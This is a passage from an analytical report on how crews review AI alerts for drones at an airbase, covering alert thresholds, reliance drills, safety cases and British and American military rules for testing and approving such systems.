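Once the software's verdict appears, the reviewer should give it some weight. Douer and Meyer explain that a person should demand less evidence of a threat after an alert and more when there is no alert. At the airbase there are 99 aircraft for every drone among all tracks, about 38 among flagged tracks and about 1,260 among unflagged ones. If both errors are equally bad and the reviewer's evidence is independent of the software's, the reviewer should call a flagged track a drone only when that evidence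 is at least 38 times as likely to appear if the track is a drone as if it is an aircraft. Without the software's verdict the threshold would be 99 times, so an alert at this setting justifies relaxing the usual standard only somewhat.

Similar calculations can test how well people combine the software's advice with their own judgment. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gave people an automated verdict and an estimate of its certainty, then compared their performance with models of how a person and an aid might combine information, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. A developer could use this kind of comparison to test whether a new display helps reviewers use the software.

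### Adjusting the threshold during operations

An alert threshold that works on a quiet night with ten people on duty may be useless during an attack when only three are on duty. The people in charge could recalculate it from the current base rate and the number of alerts the crew can review. They would choose the threshold that minimises expected harm, and raise it if it produced more alerts than the crew could check.

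When more drones are in the air, each ambiguous track is more likely to be a drone, which is a reason to lower the alert threshold. But a lower threshold produces more alerts when the crew is busier and can check fewer of them. Ranking alerts by score eases this conflict because the crew can work down the list as time allows. Commanders still need to know where the crew stopped, since leaving an alert unchecked doesn't show that the object is harmless.

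Frequent changes burden the crew, who have to be told about each one. An operator who can move the threshold may move it the wrong way, for example by raising it after a run of irritating false alarms just as an attack becomes more likely. An enemy could also send cheap decoys to overload the reviewers and get the threshold raised. Limiting how far and how fast the threshold can move would reduce these risks, as would requiring a named officer to approve any change outside those limits.

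### A separate alert for protected people and objects

A reviewer who looks for signs of a threat may overlook signs that an object is protected. A separate protective alert searches for those signs. At the airbase, it might compare each track with civilian flight plans and transponder codes. Suppose it recognises 80% of the 358 light aircraft that the first reviewer passed on, and wrongly marks 5% of the 86 drones as protected. If the crew holds fire on everything it marks, about 81 drones and 72 aircraft remain, which raises the share of correct alerts from 19% to 53%. However, the crew also holds fire on about four drones.

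Recognition software alone may not be enough, so Devitt and colleagues propose a network in which aid organisations, other civilians and armed forces could exchange standardised reports about protected sites. The network would keep a shared record that nobody could alter unnoticed. A reviewer would then have two partly independent sources, the sensor image and the reported location.

The proposal is a concept that still needs trials. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that communications in a war zone are intermittent, that an enemy can deceive recognition software, and that software is hard to keep up to date as conditions change. They add that armed forces have an interest in concealing their activities, which may limit what they share. The separate alert must also reach the people who approve an attack. The analyst's note about the school in Minab reportedly never reached them.

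Designers should not combine signs of protected status, such as a red cross on a tent, with the overall threat score. The tent could score so high for other reasons that the cross made no visible difference. The cross would remain visible if the system showed it as a separate flag that someone must resolve before an attack.

### Training with failures

Training can teach crews to recognise false alarms, which the crew that shot down the British Tornado had not learned to do. It can include obvious faults, plausible errors such as an alert for a light aircraft descending straight towards the base, and drones that the software misses. Trainees then practise finding the evidence that separates an error from a real threat. Crews who have seen these failures in training may also be less likely to lose all confidence in the system after the first bad alert.

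No experiment described here tested exactly this kind of training. In the closest study, by Wiczorek and Meyer, 80 students sorted products with an aid that was either better or worse at the task than they were. All got feedback while they practised, and half continued to get it afterwards. Continued feedback led students with the better aid to trust it more, use it more and make better decisions. Students with the worse aid also followed it, although they should have worked alone, and feedback did not correct this.

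The second result is a warning for the airbase, because the reviewer there (d′ of about 2.6) judges tracks better than the software (d′ of 2), just as the students with the worse aid were better judges than their aid. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that those students saw the task as teamwork in which nobody was clearly responsible for the decision. If they are right, training should also establish which evidence settles disagreements between the reviewer and the software.

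Trainers also have to choose how common threats will be in training. With a realistic mix at the 95% setting, a trainee would see about one drone in every 39 alerts and learn little about drones in a short session. If half the alerts were real, the trainee would learn more but might expect far too many drones on duty. Separate sessions could solve this, some with many examples to teach recognition and others with a realistic mix and a full workload. The realistic sessions would be long and mostly dull, but crews also need to practise working in those conditions.

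### Planted errors

Even well-trained reviewers may stop checking after months on duty. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing for this by deliberately adding mistakes to an AI system's advice. A user who notices and rejects the mistakes passes the drill. "Reliance" here has the broad sense of depending on a system. Companies test their own staff in a similar way with fake scam emails.

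Hunter and colleagues ask the organisation to start by choosing a mistake that is not too obvious but that the user would have avoided when working alone. The organisation then assesses the risk and runs the drill. Afterwards it checks for harm, explains the drill to the users and helps those who failed. A language model can produce the mistakes automatically if it is instructed to give a convincing wrong answer. At the airbase, an investigator might add a false "attack drone" label to a recording of an ordinary light aircraft and see whether the reviewer passes it on.

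An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but a planted alert in a live air-defence system could lead a crew to fire at a real aircraft. Hunter and colleagues advise putting safety ahead of realism where decisions are urgent or irreversible. For nuclear command and control, they rule out live drills and would run drills only in a dedicated training environment. The same restriction makes sense for any alert that could lead to a strike within minutes. For slower work, such as reviewing nominations for a target list, an organisation could plant errors in the normal queue if it had a dependable way to remove them before anyone approved an attack.

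Drills can also do harm even when they cause no accident. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or turn to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the tests. Hunter and colleagues recommend watching for these problems, but their work is a proposal rather than a trial, so how often these effects would occur is unknown.

A software system with a low threshold already produces thousands of false alarms in normal use, and an organisation can learn from them if it later establishes what each object was. Real threats are much rarer, so planting some simulated drones as well would show whether the crew has begun to ignore alerts. A drill made up only of false alarms cannot detect this, because a crew that rejected every alert would pass.

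Small drills are likely to reveal lapses only in reviewers who make them often. If a reviewer forwards 10% of false alerts, a drill with 20 planted false alerts has an 88% chance of revealing at least one lapse. If the reviewer forwards one in 360, the chance is about 5%. A clean result on 20 planted alerts therefore does not distinguish a reviewer who is good enough for the 95% setting from one who forwards several times too many false alerts.

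Hunter and colleagues suggest warning a person who fails a drill, then sending them on a course if the problem continues. They treat failures by many people as a sign of a possible fault in the organisation, and consider changing the decision process or even withdrawing the software. At the airbase, the first check would be how long each reviewer had for an alert, because a course on vigilance would not give reviewers more than 20 seconds.

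## What a safety case for a targeting alert system must show

Graded alerts, second sensors and drills can reduce the risks at the airbase, but someone still has to decide whether the whole arrangement is safe enough to use. In several dangerous industries, engineers justify that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators set the goals, and the people who build and run the system have to show how they meet them.

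Habli and his co-authors also report the main criticisms of safety cases, which are that nobody has strong evidence they work as a form of regulation and that writing one can turn into a paperwork exercise. A review highlighted this second danger after Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. A safety case for a targeting alert system would fail in the same way if its writers collected test scores for the software but only assumed that the crew checks the alerts.

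### The same software at two bases

The same software, with the same test results, can lead to very different outcomes at two airbases. Suppose both use the 95% setting, and each sees 10,000 tracks, 100 of them drones. The crew at one base checks every alert, and approves firing on 90% of the true ones and one in 360 of the false ones. It stops 86 drones and shoots down about 10 harmless aircraft. The other base is short of staff, and its crew leaves two-thirds of alerts unanswered. Of the rest, it approves firing on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, so it stops about 28 drones and shoots down about 120 harmless aircraft.

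Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York make a similar point about machine learning in general. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) says that performance figures do not measure safety directly, partly because some errors do more harm than others. Misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 mph, for example, is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph. The AMLAS method starts with the hazards of the whole system and derives what the machine-learning component must do to control them.

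Engineers following AMLAS should consider the contribution of anyone who oversees the software, and problems such as automation bias. In its cancer-screening example, the acceptable hit and false alarm rates depend partly on how much checking takes place. This is reasonable, but a lenient limit on false alarms is then only as sound as the evidence about the checking. AMLAS does not supply that evidence. It covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that a separate safety case for the whole system has shown the requirements to be right.

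### Finding the hazards

The closest worked example is a safety case for satellites that detect wildfires and alert the emergency services. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, start from the hazards that the services miss a fire or go to one that does not exist. The software must detect 95% of fires and raise no more than 52 false alerts a month. More false alerts could divert firefighters, or annoy operators so much that they ignore genuine alerts or switch the system off.

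The limit of 52 false alerts a month matches an existing service's average for the whole United States, but the safety case applies it to Oregon alone. Nationally, 52 errors are about 1% of roughly 5,000 detections a month. If the satellites correctly reported 250 fires in Oregon in a month, 52 false alerts would make up 17% of all alerts there. A targeting case should avoid this weakness. The Oregon case also leaves the safety of the overall system outside its scope, so it identifies the hazard of ignored alerts but doesn't measure how many alerts people would ignore.

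Hazard analysts often look for malfunctions, but software that raises a false alarm at a low threshold is working as its designers intended. In *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, a conference talk from the defence company Thales UK, Murali (2026) uses systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for hazards from malfunctions and "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) to look for hazards from use in unsuitable surroundings.

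Murali also describes assurance that becomes stricter as a system gains autonomy. This makes sense if the people who supervise less autonomous systems catch errors. Where approval takes one click and twenty seconds, a system with human approval may need as much evidence as one without a person in the loop.

In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a study for the U.S. Navy, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) trace the dangers of such aids to the behaviour of AI, its data and the way people and machines work together. They suggest that engagement decisions may have to become more automated when time is very short. Analysts should list the switch to greater automation as a separate hazard, because it removes the operator's check that justified the low alert threshold. Patriot's automatic mode removed that check when a battery shot down the F-18 in 2003.

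### An outline argument

The top claim for the airbase might be that the software, the crew and their procedures are together acceptably safe for warning of attack drones near this base, in the listed conditions, with thresholds within the approved range and at least the stated number of people on duty. The claim needs every one of these limits because the evidence will cover only the tested arrangement.

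| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm leads to a strike on civilians or friendly forces | At the 95% setting, the crew fires on no more than one false alarm in 360 | Trials with trained crews; proof that no alert can reach a launcher as an identification; tests of the second sensor and the protective alert |
| A miss costs lives | The software and crew together stop an agreed share of drones, and other defences cover the rest | Tests on drones the developers never saw, separated by type and weather; crew trials |
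| Operators ignore true alerts | The crew examines nearly all true alerts in time to act, even at the highest permitted alert rate | Trials under a full workload; records of unanswered alerts in service |
| Somebody changes the threshold in the field | Nobody can move it outside the approved range unnoticed, and everyone who uses the alerts learns of each change | Attempts to bypass the limits; change logs; exercises in which the setting changes during a shift |

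The figures in these claims depend on one another. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a framework for breaking down a whole-system safety target into numerical requirements for components. Suppose commanders want the software and crew together to stop 95% of drones. If the crew approves only 90% of true alerts, no software can meet this target. If the crew approves 97%, the software must catch about 98% of drones, which at a d′ of 2 means more than 5,000 false alarms instead of 3,580. The extra alerts may push the crew's approval rate below 97%, so the figures must be recalculated.

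The one-in-360 limit shows whether a threshold is consistent with a stated view of the two errors, but not whether shooting down about ten harmless aircraft is acceptable. AMLAS suggests taking acceptance criteria from an existing system, from standards or from people who understand the setting. At the airbase, the obvious comparison is with the same crew working without the software, measured by how many drones it stops and how many harmless aircraft it shoots down.

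To address fairness, Habli and colleagues' ethical argument also requires developers to rule out arrangements in which some groups bear risk but receive no benefit. The people at the base gain protection from the drone alerts, while a passing civilian pilot may gain nothing and could be shot down. A strict reading of this requirement would exclude many military systems, so developers of a targeting system would have to justify the exception openly in the safety case or reduce the pilot's risk.

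A safety case also needs somebody to argue against it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) that record doubts as "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as an exercise in which the crew fired on a light aircraft. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as a trial in which every crew was fresh and knew the researchers were watching. Whoever writes the safety case must answer each defeater or accept less confidence in the claim. Reviewers can use defeaters to challenge a safety case that might otherwise contain only favourable evidence.

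### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a safety case must show that the software misses fewer than 1% of drones. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of detecting *n* independent test drones in a row would be 0.99*ⁿ*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. So if the software detects all 299 drones in a trial, testers can claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A trial that permits one miss needs 473 drones, and one that permits two needs 628. Testers must fix the size of the trial and the permitted number of misses beforehand, because if they keep restarting the trial, the software will eventually pass by luck.

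A good system can easily fail this test. Software with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 drones. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to 74%, but at a d′ of 2 the software would need a threshold so low that it flagged about 8,500 of the 9,900 light aircraft. An official who asks for a miss rate below 1% without asking about false alarms may therefore get software that raises an alert on almost everything.

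The same arithmetic applies to the crew. The table gives the number of false alarms a crew would have to reject in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fires on few enough of them. The calculation again assumes that shooting down a civilian aircraft is as bad as missing a drone.

| Setting | Highest share of false alarms the crew may fire on | False alarms to reject without a mistake | Time at a minute each |
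|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 1 in 99 | about 300 | 5 hours |
| Threshold set to catch 95% | 1 in 360 | about 1,080 | 18 hours |
| Threshold set to catch 99% | 1 in 1,400 | about 4,200 | 70 hours |

Lowering the threshold therefore increases the crew's workload and requires more evidence about the crew. An organisation that can run only five hours of error-free testing cannot justify the 95% setting, even if its crew is good enough.

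All these figures assume the tests are independent. Three hundred radar recordings from ten drone flights are much weaker evidence than recordings from 300 flights, because a drone that is easy to detect in one recording is probably easy to detect in the next. Even a correlation of 0.1 between recordings from the same flight reduces 300 recordings to the equivalent of about 77 independent ones. Detecting the drone in all 300 would support a claim that the miss rate is below about 4%, not 1%.

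Testers also need data that the development team cannot access. Hawkins and colleagues keep these data, used for final verification, separate from the data for building a model and the data for testing it during development. If an engineer chooses the threshold that looks best on the verification data, the final score will probably overstate the system's performance.

A trial in which half the objects are threats overstates how often alerts will be right when threats are rare. Testers can correct for this in the software's results by using the expected base rate, but they cannot safely do the same for the crew, whose hit and false alarm rates may change when drones become rare. A reviewer who has just found a drone behind most alerts may approve the next one more readily.

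At least some crew trials therefore need a realistic mix of threats and harmless objects. To see 299 true alerts in such a mix, crews would have to check about 11,600 alerts, which would take some 190 hours at a minute each. Two dozen reviewers could do this in one eight-hour shift. That would be a large but possible trial for a system that helps decide when to fire missiles.

### Trials with trained crews

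The people in these trials should be those who will use the system, with the training and staffing they will have in service. The most useful measurements are:

- the share of true alerts and the share of false alerts that the crew approves;
- the share of alerts that nobody opens, counted separately from those the crew examines and rejects;
- the time from each alert to a decision;
- the share of unflagged drones that the crew finds for itself;
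- the same crew's results without the software.

The time taken to decide matters because a correct decision can come too late. A drone that flies at 180 km/h and first appears 15 km away reaches the base in five minutes. If it is the tenth alert in one reviewer's queue and each check takes a minute, the drone will arrive before the reviewer gets to its alert, so the trial should count it as missed.

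Comparing operators' results with and without the software shows whether it helps at all, and in the Canadian sonar experiment it did not. AMLAS gives an example that compares software for diagnosing eye disease with eight specialists on the same cases, but this does not show how well a specialist performs with the software's advice.

The workload should include radio calls, other duties and interruptions, since laboratory experiments have shown how much competing tasks affect monitoring. Trial organisers should test the crew late in a long shift as well as at the start. They should also find an operating limit by raising the alert rate until performance falls below the required level. If three reviewers can each spend half their time on alerts and need a minute for each alert, they can check 90 alerts an hour, which corresponds to about 245 tracks at the 95% setting. If the airspace often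 contains more traffic than that, the approval should require more reviewers or a higher threshold.

Even a careful trial probably shows crews at their best, because people tend to take more care when they know researchers are watching. Later drills in service can show whether performance has slipped.

### Keeping control of the threshold

A safety case for one alert threshold provides little evidence about safety at another. Engineers can use recorded scores to calculate the software's hit and false alarm rates at any setting without new flights, but they cannot calculate how the crew would respond. Even if a crew coped with 1,650 alerts at the neutral setting, it might not cope at a setting that produces 3,670.

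The alert threshold should be part of the approved design, like the software version. The safety case would specify the range that the trials covered, the officer who may change the threshold within that range, and the higher authority who may set it outside the range. Before a change takes effect, the system could estimate the new number of alerts per hour and compare it with the number the crew can check. The crew and everyone above them in the chain of command would have to acknowledge the new setting. A log would record who changed it and why, and a temporary setting would expire unless somebody renewed it.

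The Dstl templates include one for systems that change over time. It has separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that people implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. Separating these claims would expose different mistakes in changing the threshold. A commander might have good reason to lower it, but two of the five consoles might fail to update, so that reviewers in the same room unknowingly see different alerts.

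The effective threshold can also change while the number on the display stays the same. Retraining the model, replacing the radar or rewriting a prompt could shift the scores. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that outside suppliers may update a language model without notice and beyond the system owner's control. An armed force could require a fixed version in its contract and replay a standard set of labelled recordings after every update. If the hit rate or false alarm rate changes by more than an agreed amount, the earlier crew trials no longer apply.

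In an emergency, a commander may need a setting that nobody has tested. Commanders would probably abandon a flat ban on untested settings in the first serious attack. A better rule would let them lower the threshold but require a separate identification, for example from a camera or an aircraft, before anyone fires on an alert that the tested setting would not have raised.

### Limits on place and conditions

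*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from those in their training data. For example, a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might perform badly in Germany or Russia. Users do not always notice when performance drops, so the paper calls for testers to establish where a system works well and where it doesn't, and to tell the users.

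The wildfire case shows how to write such limits down. It lists land types, fire sizes, cloud cover, seasons and times of day, and it excludes deserts, the sea, night-time and fires smaller than 30 metres across. It also shows how hard it is to match the data to the intended place. The labelled images used for development came from South America in 2018, but the system was intended for Oregon. The developers also tested the model on images of Oregon, but these had no labels, so the tests could reveal strange behaviour but not measure the miss rate.

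A list of conditions soon becomes too long to test fully. Four types of drone, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1% in each would take almost 7,200 test drones with no misses. One option is to pool the results and admit that the claim holds only on average, which may hide a serious weakness against one type of drone in fog. Other options are to approve fewer conditions or make a more modest claim about each.

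Habli and colleagues ask for an argument that a system remains safe both within and outside its intended conditions. Switching off the alerts in fog could mislead a crew that takes silence as a sign that no drone is near. The display should show that the software is not covering the area, and the procedure should specify who will watch it instead. The Dstl monitor template has separate guards for a system's environment, health and behaviour. At the airbase, these might detect fog, a failing radar and a sudden jump in the number of alerts.

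### Monitoring and suspending use

The wildfire designers plan to compare alerts with other sources of fire data during operation and update the software if necessary. An airbase could similarly compare alerts with civil flight records, which would identify many false alarms within a day. Misses are much harder to find. At the 95% setting, about 6,300 tracks raise no alert and five of them are drones, so a random check of 300 unflagged tracks has only about a 21% chance of including at least one drone. Checking the tracks that scored just below the threshold would find more misses, and so would investigating every drone that reaches the base.

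The number of alerts barely changes when drones become ten times rarer, so a stable number does not show that the system is still working well. Staff should also track how long reviewers spend on each alert, how many alerts they leave unopened and how often they reject one. Review times could fall because reviewers have become more skilled or because they have stopped examining the alerts, and drills can help staff tell which.

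The safety case should state in advance when use must stop, because people who depend on a system may find reasons to continue. Some events justify an immediate halt to firing on alerts, such as a strike on a harmless aircraft, an unexplained threshold change or an untested software update. Other events, such as a backlog of alerts that would take longer to clear than a drone takes to arrive, may require only a higher threshold or more staff.

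A numerical trigger for suspending use can produce false alarms and misses. Suppose commanders suspend use if a crew wrongly approves three or more of 300 false alerts in exercises. A crew with an error rate of one in 360, just meeting the limit, would trigger a suspension about 5% of the time. A crew with an error rate of one in 100, far above the limit, would trigger one only 58% of the time. Longer exercises improve both figures. Until the results are in, commanders have to choose which of the two errors they would rather risk, as the software's designers did.

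Suspending a system also reduces protection, as happened when Patriot batteries lost their authority to fire in 2003. The safety case should therefore include a tested fallback, such as the same crew working at a higher threshold or without the software, and an estimate of how many drones it would miss. It should also specify the evidence needed to resume full use and who would judge that evidence.

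### What the published methods supply

A safety case for a targeting alert system can build on existing work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake. It follows the AMLAS method, which produces 34 pieces of evidence over six stages: scope, requirements, data, model building, verification and deployment. But the brake acts without waiting for a reviewer, so the example offers little guidance on how to argue that a reviewer is effective.

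The York BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument connects the layers that AMLAS leaves separate. Its ethical argument rests on one about the whole system, which rests on arguments about the AI models. The system argument covers over-reliance and under-reliance. Habli and colleagues write that human oversight becomes a weaker safeguard if people cannot exercise independent judgement, and that some organisations discourage staff from disagreeing with AI.

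The January 2026 framework from Lee and colleagues classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case can contain, and offers reusable patterns. One pattern is for systems that have no settled right answers to test against, and another is for systems that are updated often. Both problems arise in targeting, where nobody may ever learn whether a person on a list was a combatant. The "threshold-based" pattern concerns how much risk is acceptable, not the score at which software raises an alert. The framework's case study is a system that evaluates government tenders.

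| Method | Main contribution | Treatment of people who use the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Evidence about the machine-learning component, from requirements to deployment | Tells engineers to take account of oversight and automation bias when setting requirements |
| York BIG argument | Links between ethical, system and model arguments | Places over-reliance and under-reliance in the system argument |
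| Dstl templates | Arguments about requirements, hazards, monitors, sensors and changes; recorded doubts | Has no separate template for operators who act on advice |
| January 2026 framework | Types of claim and evidence; patterns for missing answers and for updates | Has no pattern devoted to operators' reliance |

How people use advice is the least developed part of all four. All recognise that people matter, but none specifies how many alerts a reviewer should face in a trial, how busy that reviewer should be or what error rate is low enough. Probasco and colleagues come closer to the right question for a military buyer when they ask what the person and machine can do as a single system in a given context. However, they offer this as a starting point for commanders, not a test method.

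Anyone writing a safety case for a targeting system would have to fill the gap with their own crew trials. The laboratory research helps them decide what to measure, but its error rates, such as the West Point cadets' 8.3%, cannot replace the results of those trials.

### If nobody can test combat in advance

Critics can object that no trial reproduces war. Assaad and Williams (2026) write in *Technology and tactics* that realistic tests of a military AI system may be impossible until people have made decisions and seen the consequences. They treat the software, the decision maker and the organisation as one system whose behaviour can be hard or impossible to predict from its parts. Probasco and colleagues add that, apart from those based on physics, few combat models have ever been adequately validated. An enemy will also look for weaknesses that the testers missed.

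The objection is strongest for decisions about whether a state should use force at all, which Assaad and Williams discuss. Such decisions are rare and varied. A drone alert system makes thousands of similar judgements, many of them about ordinary peacetime civilian traffic. An armed force can run the software at a base for months in "shadow" mode, with nobody acting on its alerts, to learn its false alarm rate there. It can also fly its own drones at the base to estimate the miss rate.

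Trials are also more informative when a crew fails than when it passes. A crew that checks every alert in an exercise may still panic in an attack, but a crew that cannot keep up with 90 alerts an hour in an exercise is very unlikely to manage under missile fire. Testing can therefore rule out many unsafe arrangements, even if it cannot prove that any particular arrangement is safe.

The approval should restrict how people use the system in conditions that have not been tested. If no trial has covered a massed attack, for example, the approval can require a separate identification before anyone fires during one, even though some drones will get through. If commanders decide that the threat is too urgent for this restriction, they accept an unmeasured risk to civilian and friendly aircraft, and the safety case should record that decision and the name of the person who made it.

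## Military rules for testing and approving these systems

Commanders who approve an alert system must also follow their own armed force's rules and the laws of war. Two of the main national rules, Britain's JSP 936 and the American Directive 3000.09, do not mention an alert threshold or say who should approve one. Both call for testing and training that nobody could do well without considering the threshold, so whether it is properly considered depends largely on how officials apply the general wording.

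### Britain's rule on confidence and reliance

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) explicitly covers decision-support tools and software that detects and identifies objects in surveillance data. Its central requirement is that confidence in a system be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". Risk owners, the people who answer for a system's risks, must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence justifies that confidence. At the airbase, they would need evidence about the crew as well as the software, because the commander relies on the crew's checks.

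In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice. The table applies the most relevant provisions to the airbase.

| Provision | Force | What it could mean at the airbase |
|---|---|---|
| Define performance targets for the operating context and show that the AI meets them | Must | Targets for missed drones and false alarms, though the directive does not specify which errors to count |
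| Define the operating context and explain it to risk owners and operators | Must | The crew learns where and in what weather the software works, but not necessarily its threshold |
| Justify and document choices made in designing the algorithm | Should | A written reason for choosing the 95% setting |
| Give users measures of uncertainty they can understand | Should | Graded alerts, or the share of alerts that are correct |
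| Monitor the AI's performance in use | Must | Probably a count of false alarms, though the directive does not ask for one |
| Have a relevant expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions | Should | A qualified person examines each alert before anyone fires |

The last provision is the weakest point for a system with a low threshold, because the directive recommends the expert check but does not require it. Other provisions partly make up for this by requiring an organisation to set out where people exercise control and who is accountable, and to analyse how people contribute to the system's safety. A careful analyst would notice that the check was missing, but a hurried one might write only "operator approves".

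The approval process has a similar weakness because it assumes that safeguards will work as intended. Officials rate the ethical risk of each use by its residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain with working safeguards, and the rating determines who must approve it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, critical and severe risks go to one of its most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, while individual organisations such as the Army can handle moderate and minor ones.

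The main safeguard at the airbase is the crew's check. If it worked perfectly, no false alarm would lead to a strike, and the remaining risk to civilian aircraft would look small. If the crew fired on one false alarm in ten, it would shoot down about 358 harmless aircraft for every 10,000 tracks. Officials who assume the check works could therefore send the decision to someone too junior. The directive gives "AI in kinetic effects" special attention, but does not make clear whether this includes a tool that only proposes targets.

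After a system is updated, for example by retraining it on new data, testers must check both old and new behaviour, and users must take part in the testing. The directive does not settle whether lowering the threshold in the field counts as an update. A local commander could reasonably think it does not, because the model stays the same.

One provision requires people to mark any document or image they produce with AI as AI-assisted. This addresses a failure that no threshold could prevent. If the rule had applied to the American analyst whose chatbot error nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship, commanders would have known that AI had contributed to the intelligence report.

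### How far Britain has put the directive into practice

The ministry describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot comply with a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk. The second part of the directive contains guidance on ethical risk assessment. *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards for defence projects, described this part as unavailable to the general public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains more about thresholds.

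Each UK defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round of these statements and describes implementation as "at a formative stage". The senior officers do not test or certify systems, and local staff handle most risks. In their statements, all the organisations identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge.

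The officer at the airbase would therefore probably depend on a local team to notice an unsafe threshold. Newer guidance may give that team somewhere to record it. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker describes a handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre with templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and system cards, which document the wider system and its risks. A system card could easily include the approved threshold range and the staffing level at which crews tested it.

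The ministry has promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review by November 2026. Changing "should" to "must" in the rule on expert checks, for alerts that could lead to a strike, would fix the most serious weakness without a new approval process.

### What the American directive covers

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The version issued in January 2023 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may include software that points out possible targets to its operator. The directive applies only to weapon systems.

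Whether the rule covers an alert tool therefore depends on where the tool is installed. It probably covers alert software built into a Patriot battery, but probably not the same software in a headquarters that plans strikes. The headquarters could still use the alerts to choose whom to attack, so a rule that applies only to weapons can leave out the place where staff make the most important judgement.

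Where the directive applies, forces must test weapons under realistic conditions and test them again after changes. Operators need training in a system's limitations, and displays must show its status in a way they can understand. "Status" could sensibly be read to include the current alert threshold, but the directive does not require that reading. Designers must minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, but the directive does not require a record of false alarms that a crew caught in time.

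Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt, as are some supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they do not select people as targets. An airbase that switched from crew approval to automatic firing might therefore not need this review, although the switch would remove the check that justified its low threshold. The exemption exists because a missile may arrive before anyone can approve an engagement, but commanders still need evidence that automatic firing is safe near civilian traffic.

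For AI that falls outside the directive, the Pentagon relies on its general rules for testing and buying equipment and on its principles for "responsible AI". The principles include six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which call for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who led a government review of how the Pentagon applies them. She said the department had signalled that it wanted people to follow the tenets, but that they were "not a department instruction".

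### The 2026 strategy and its oversight

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts more weight on speed. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarises the strategy. The strategy sets new development timelines, calls for an "AI first" fighting force, and directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. Those measurements could show whether an alert system stops more drones, but they would show the harm from false alarms only if officials chose to count those alarms.

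Under the strategy, responsible AI must use models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This leaves decisions about lawful use to the government rather than its suppliers. It could also remove a safeguard, such as a supplier's requirement that a person check each alert. The military would then need its own equivalent rule.

GAO also examined whether the Pentagon has enough staff to oversee its use of AI. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by that month. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. The council where officials discuss problems with applying the principles did not meet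 from late 2024 until August 2025, and GAO warned that it could lapse again because it had no charter.

These figures do not show that any particular system is unsafe. Individual services and agencies do most of the work, and the division does not have to approve every use. But people who interpret the principles differently have fewer places to get help. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the council's break they ran into problems that more collaboration might have eased.

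GAO's survey of ten AI projects gives more direct evidence of how the principles work in practice. KJZZ reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey is small, and some projects were at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Still, a team that has not planned monitoring is unlikely to learn its system's false alarm rate in use.

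The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Its response to GAO's earlier recommendation to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce is a reason for caution. In August 2024, the Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. GAO had received no further information by September 2025.

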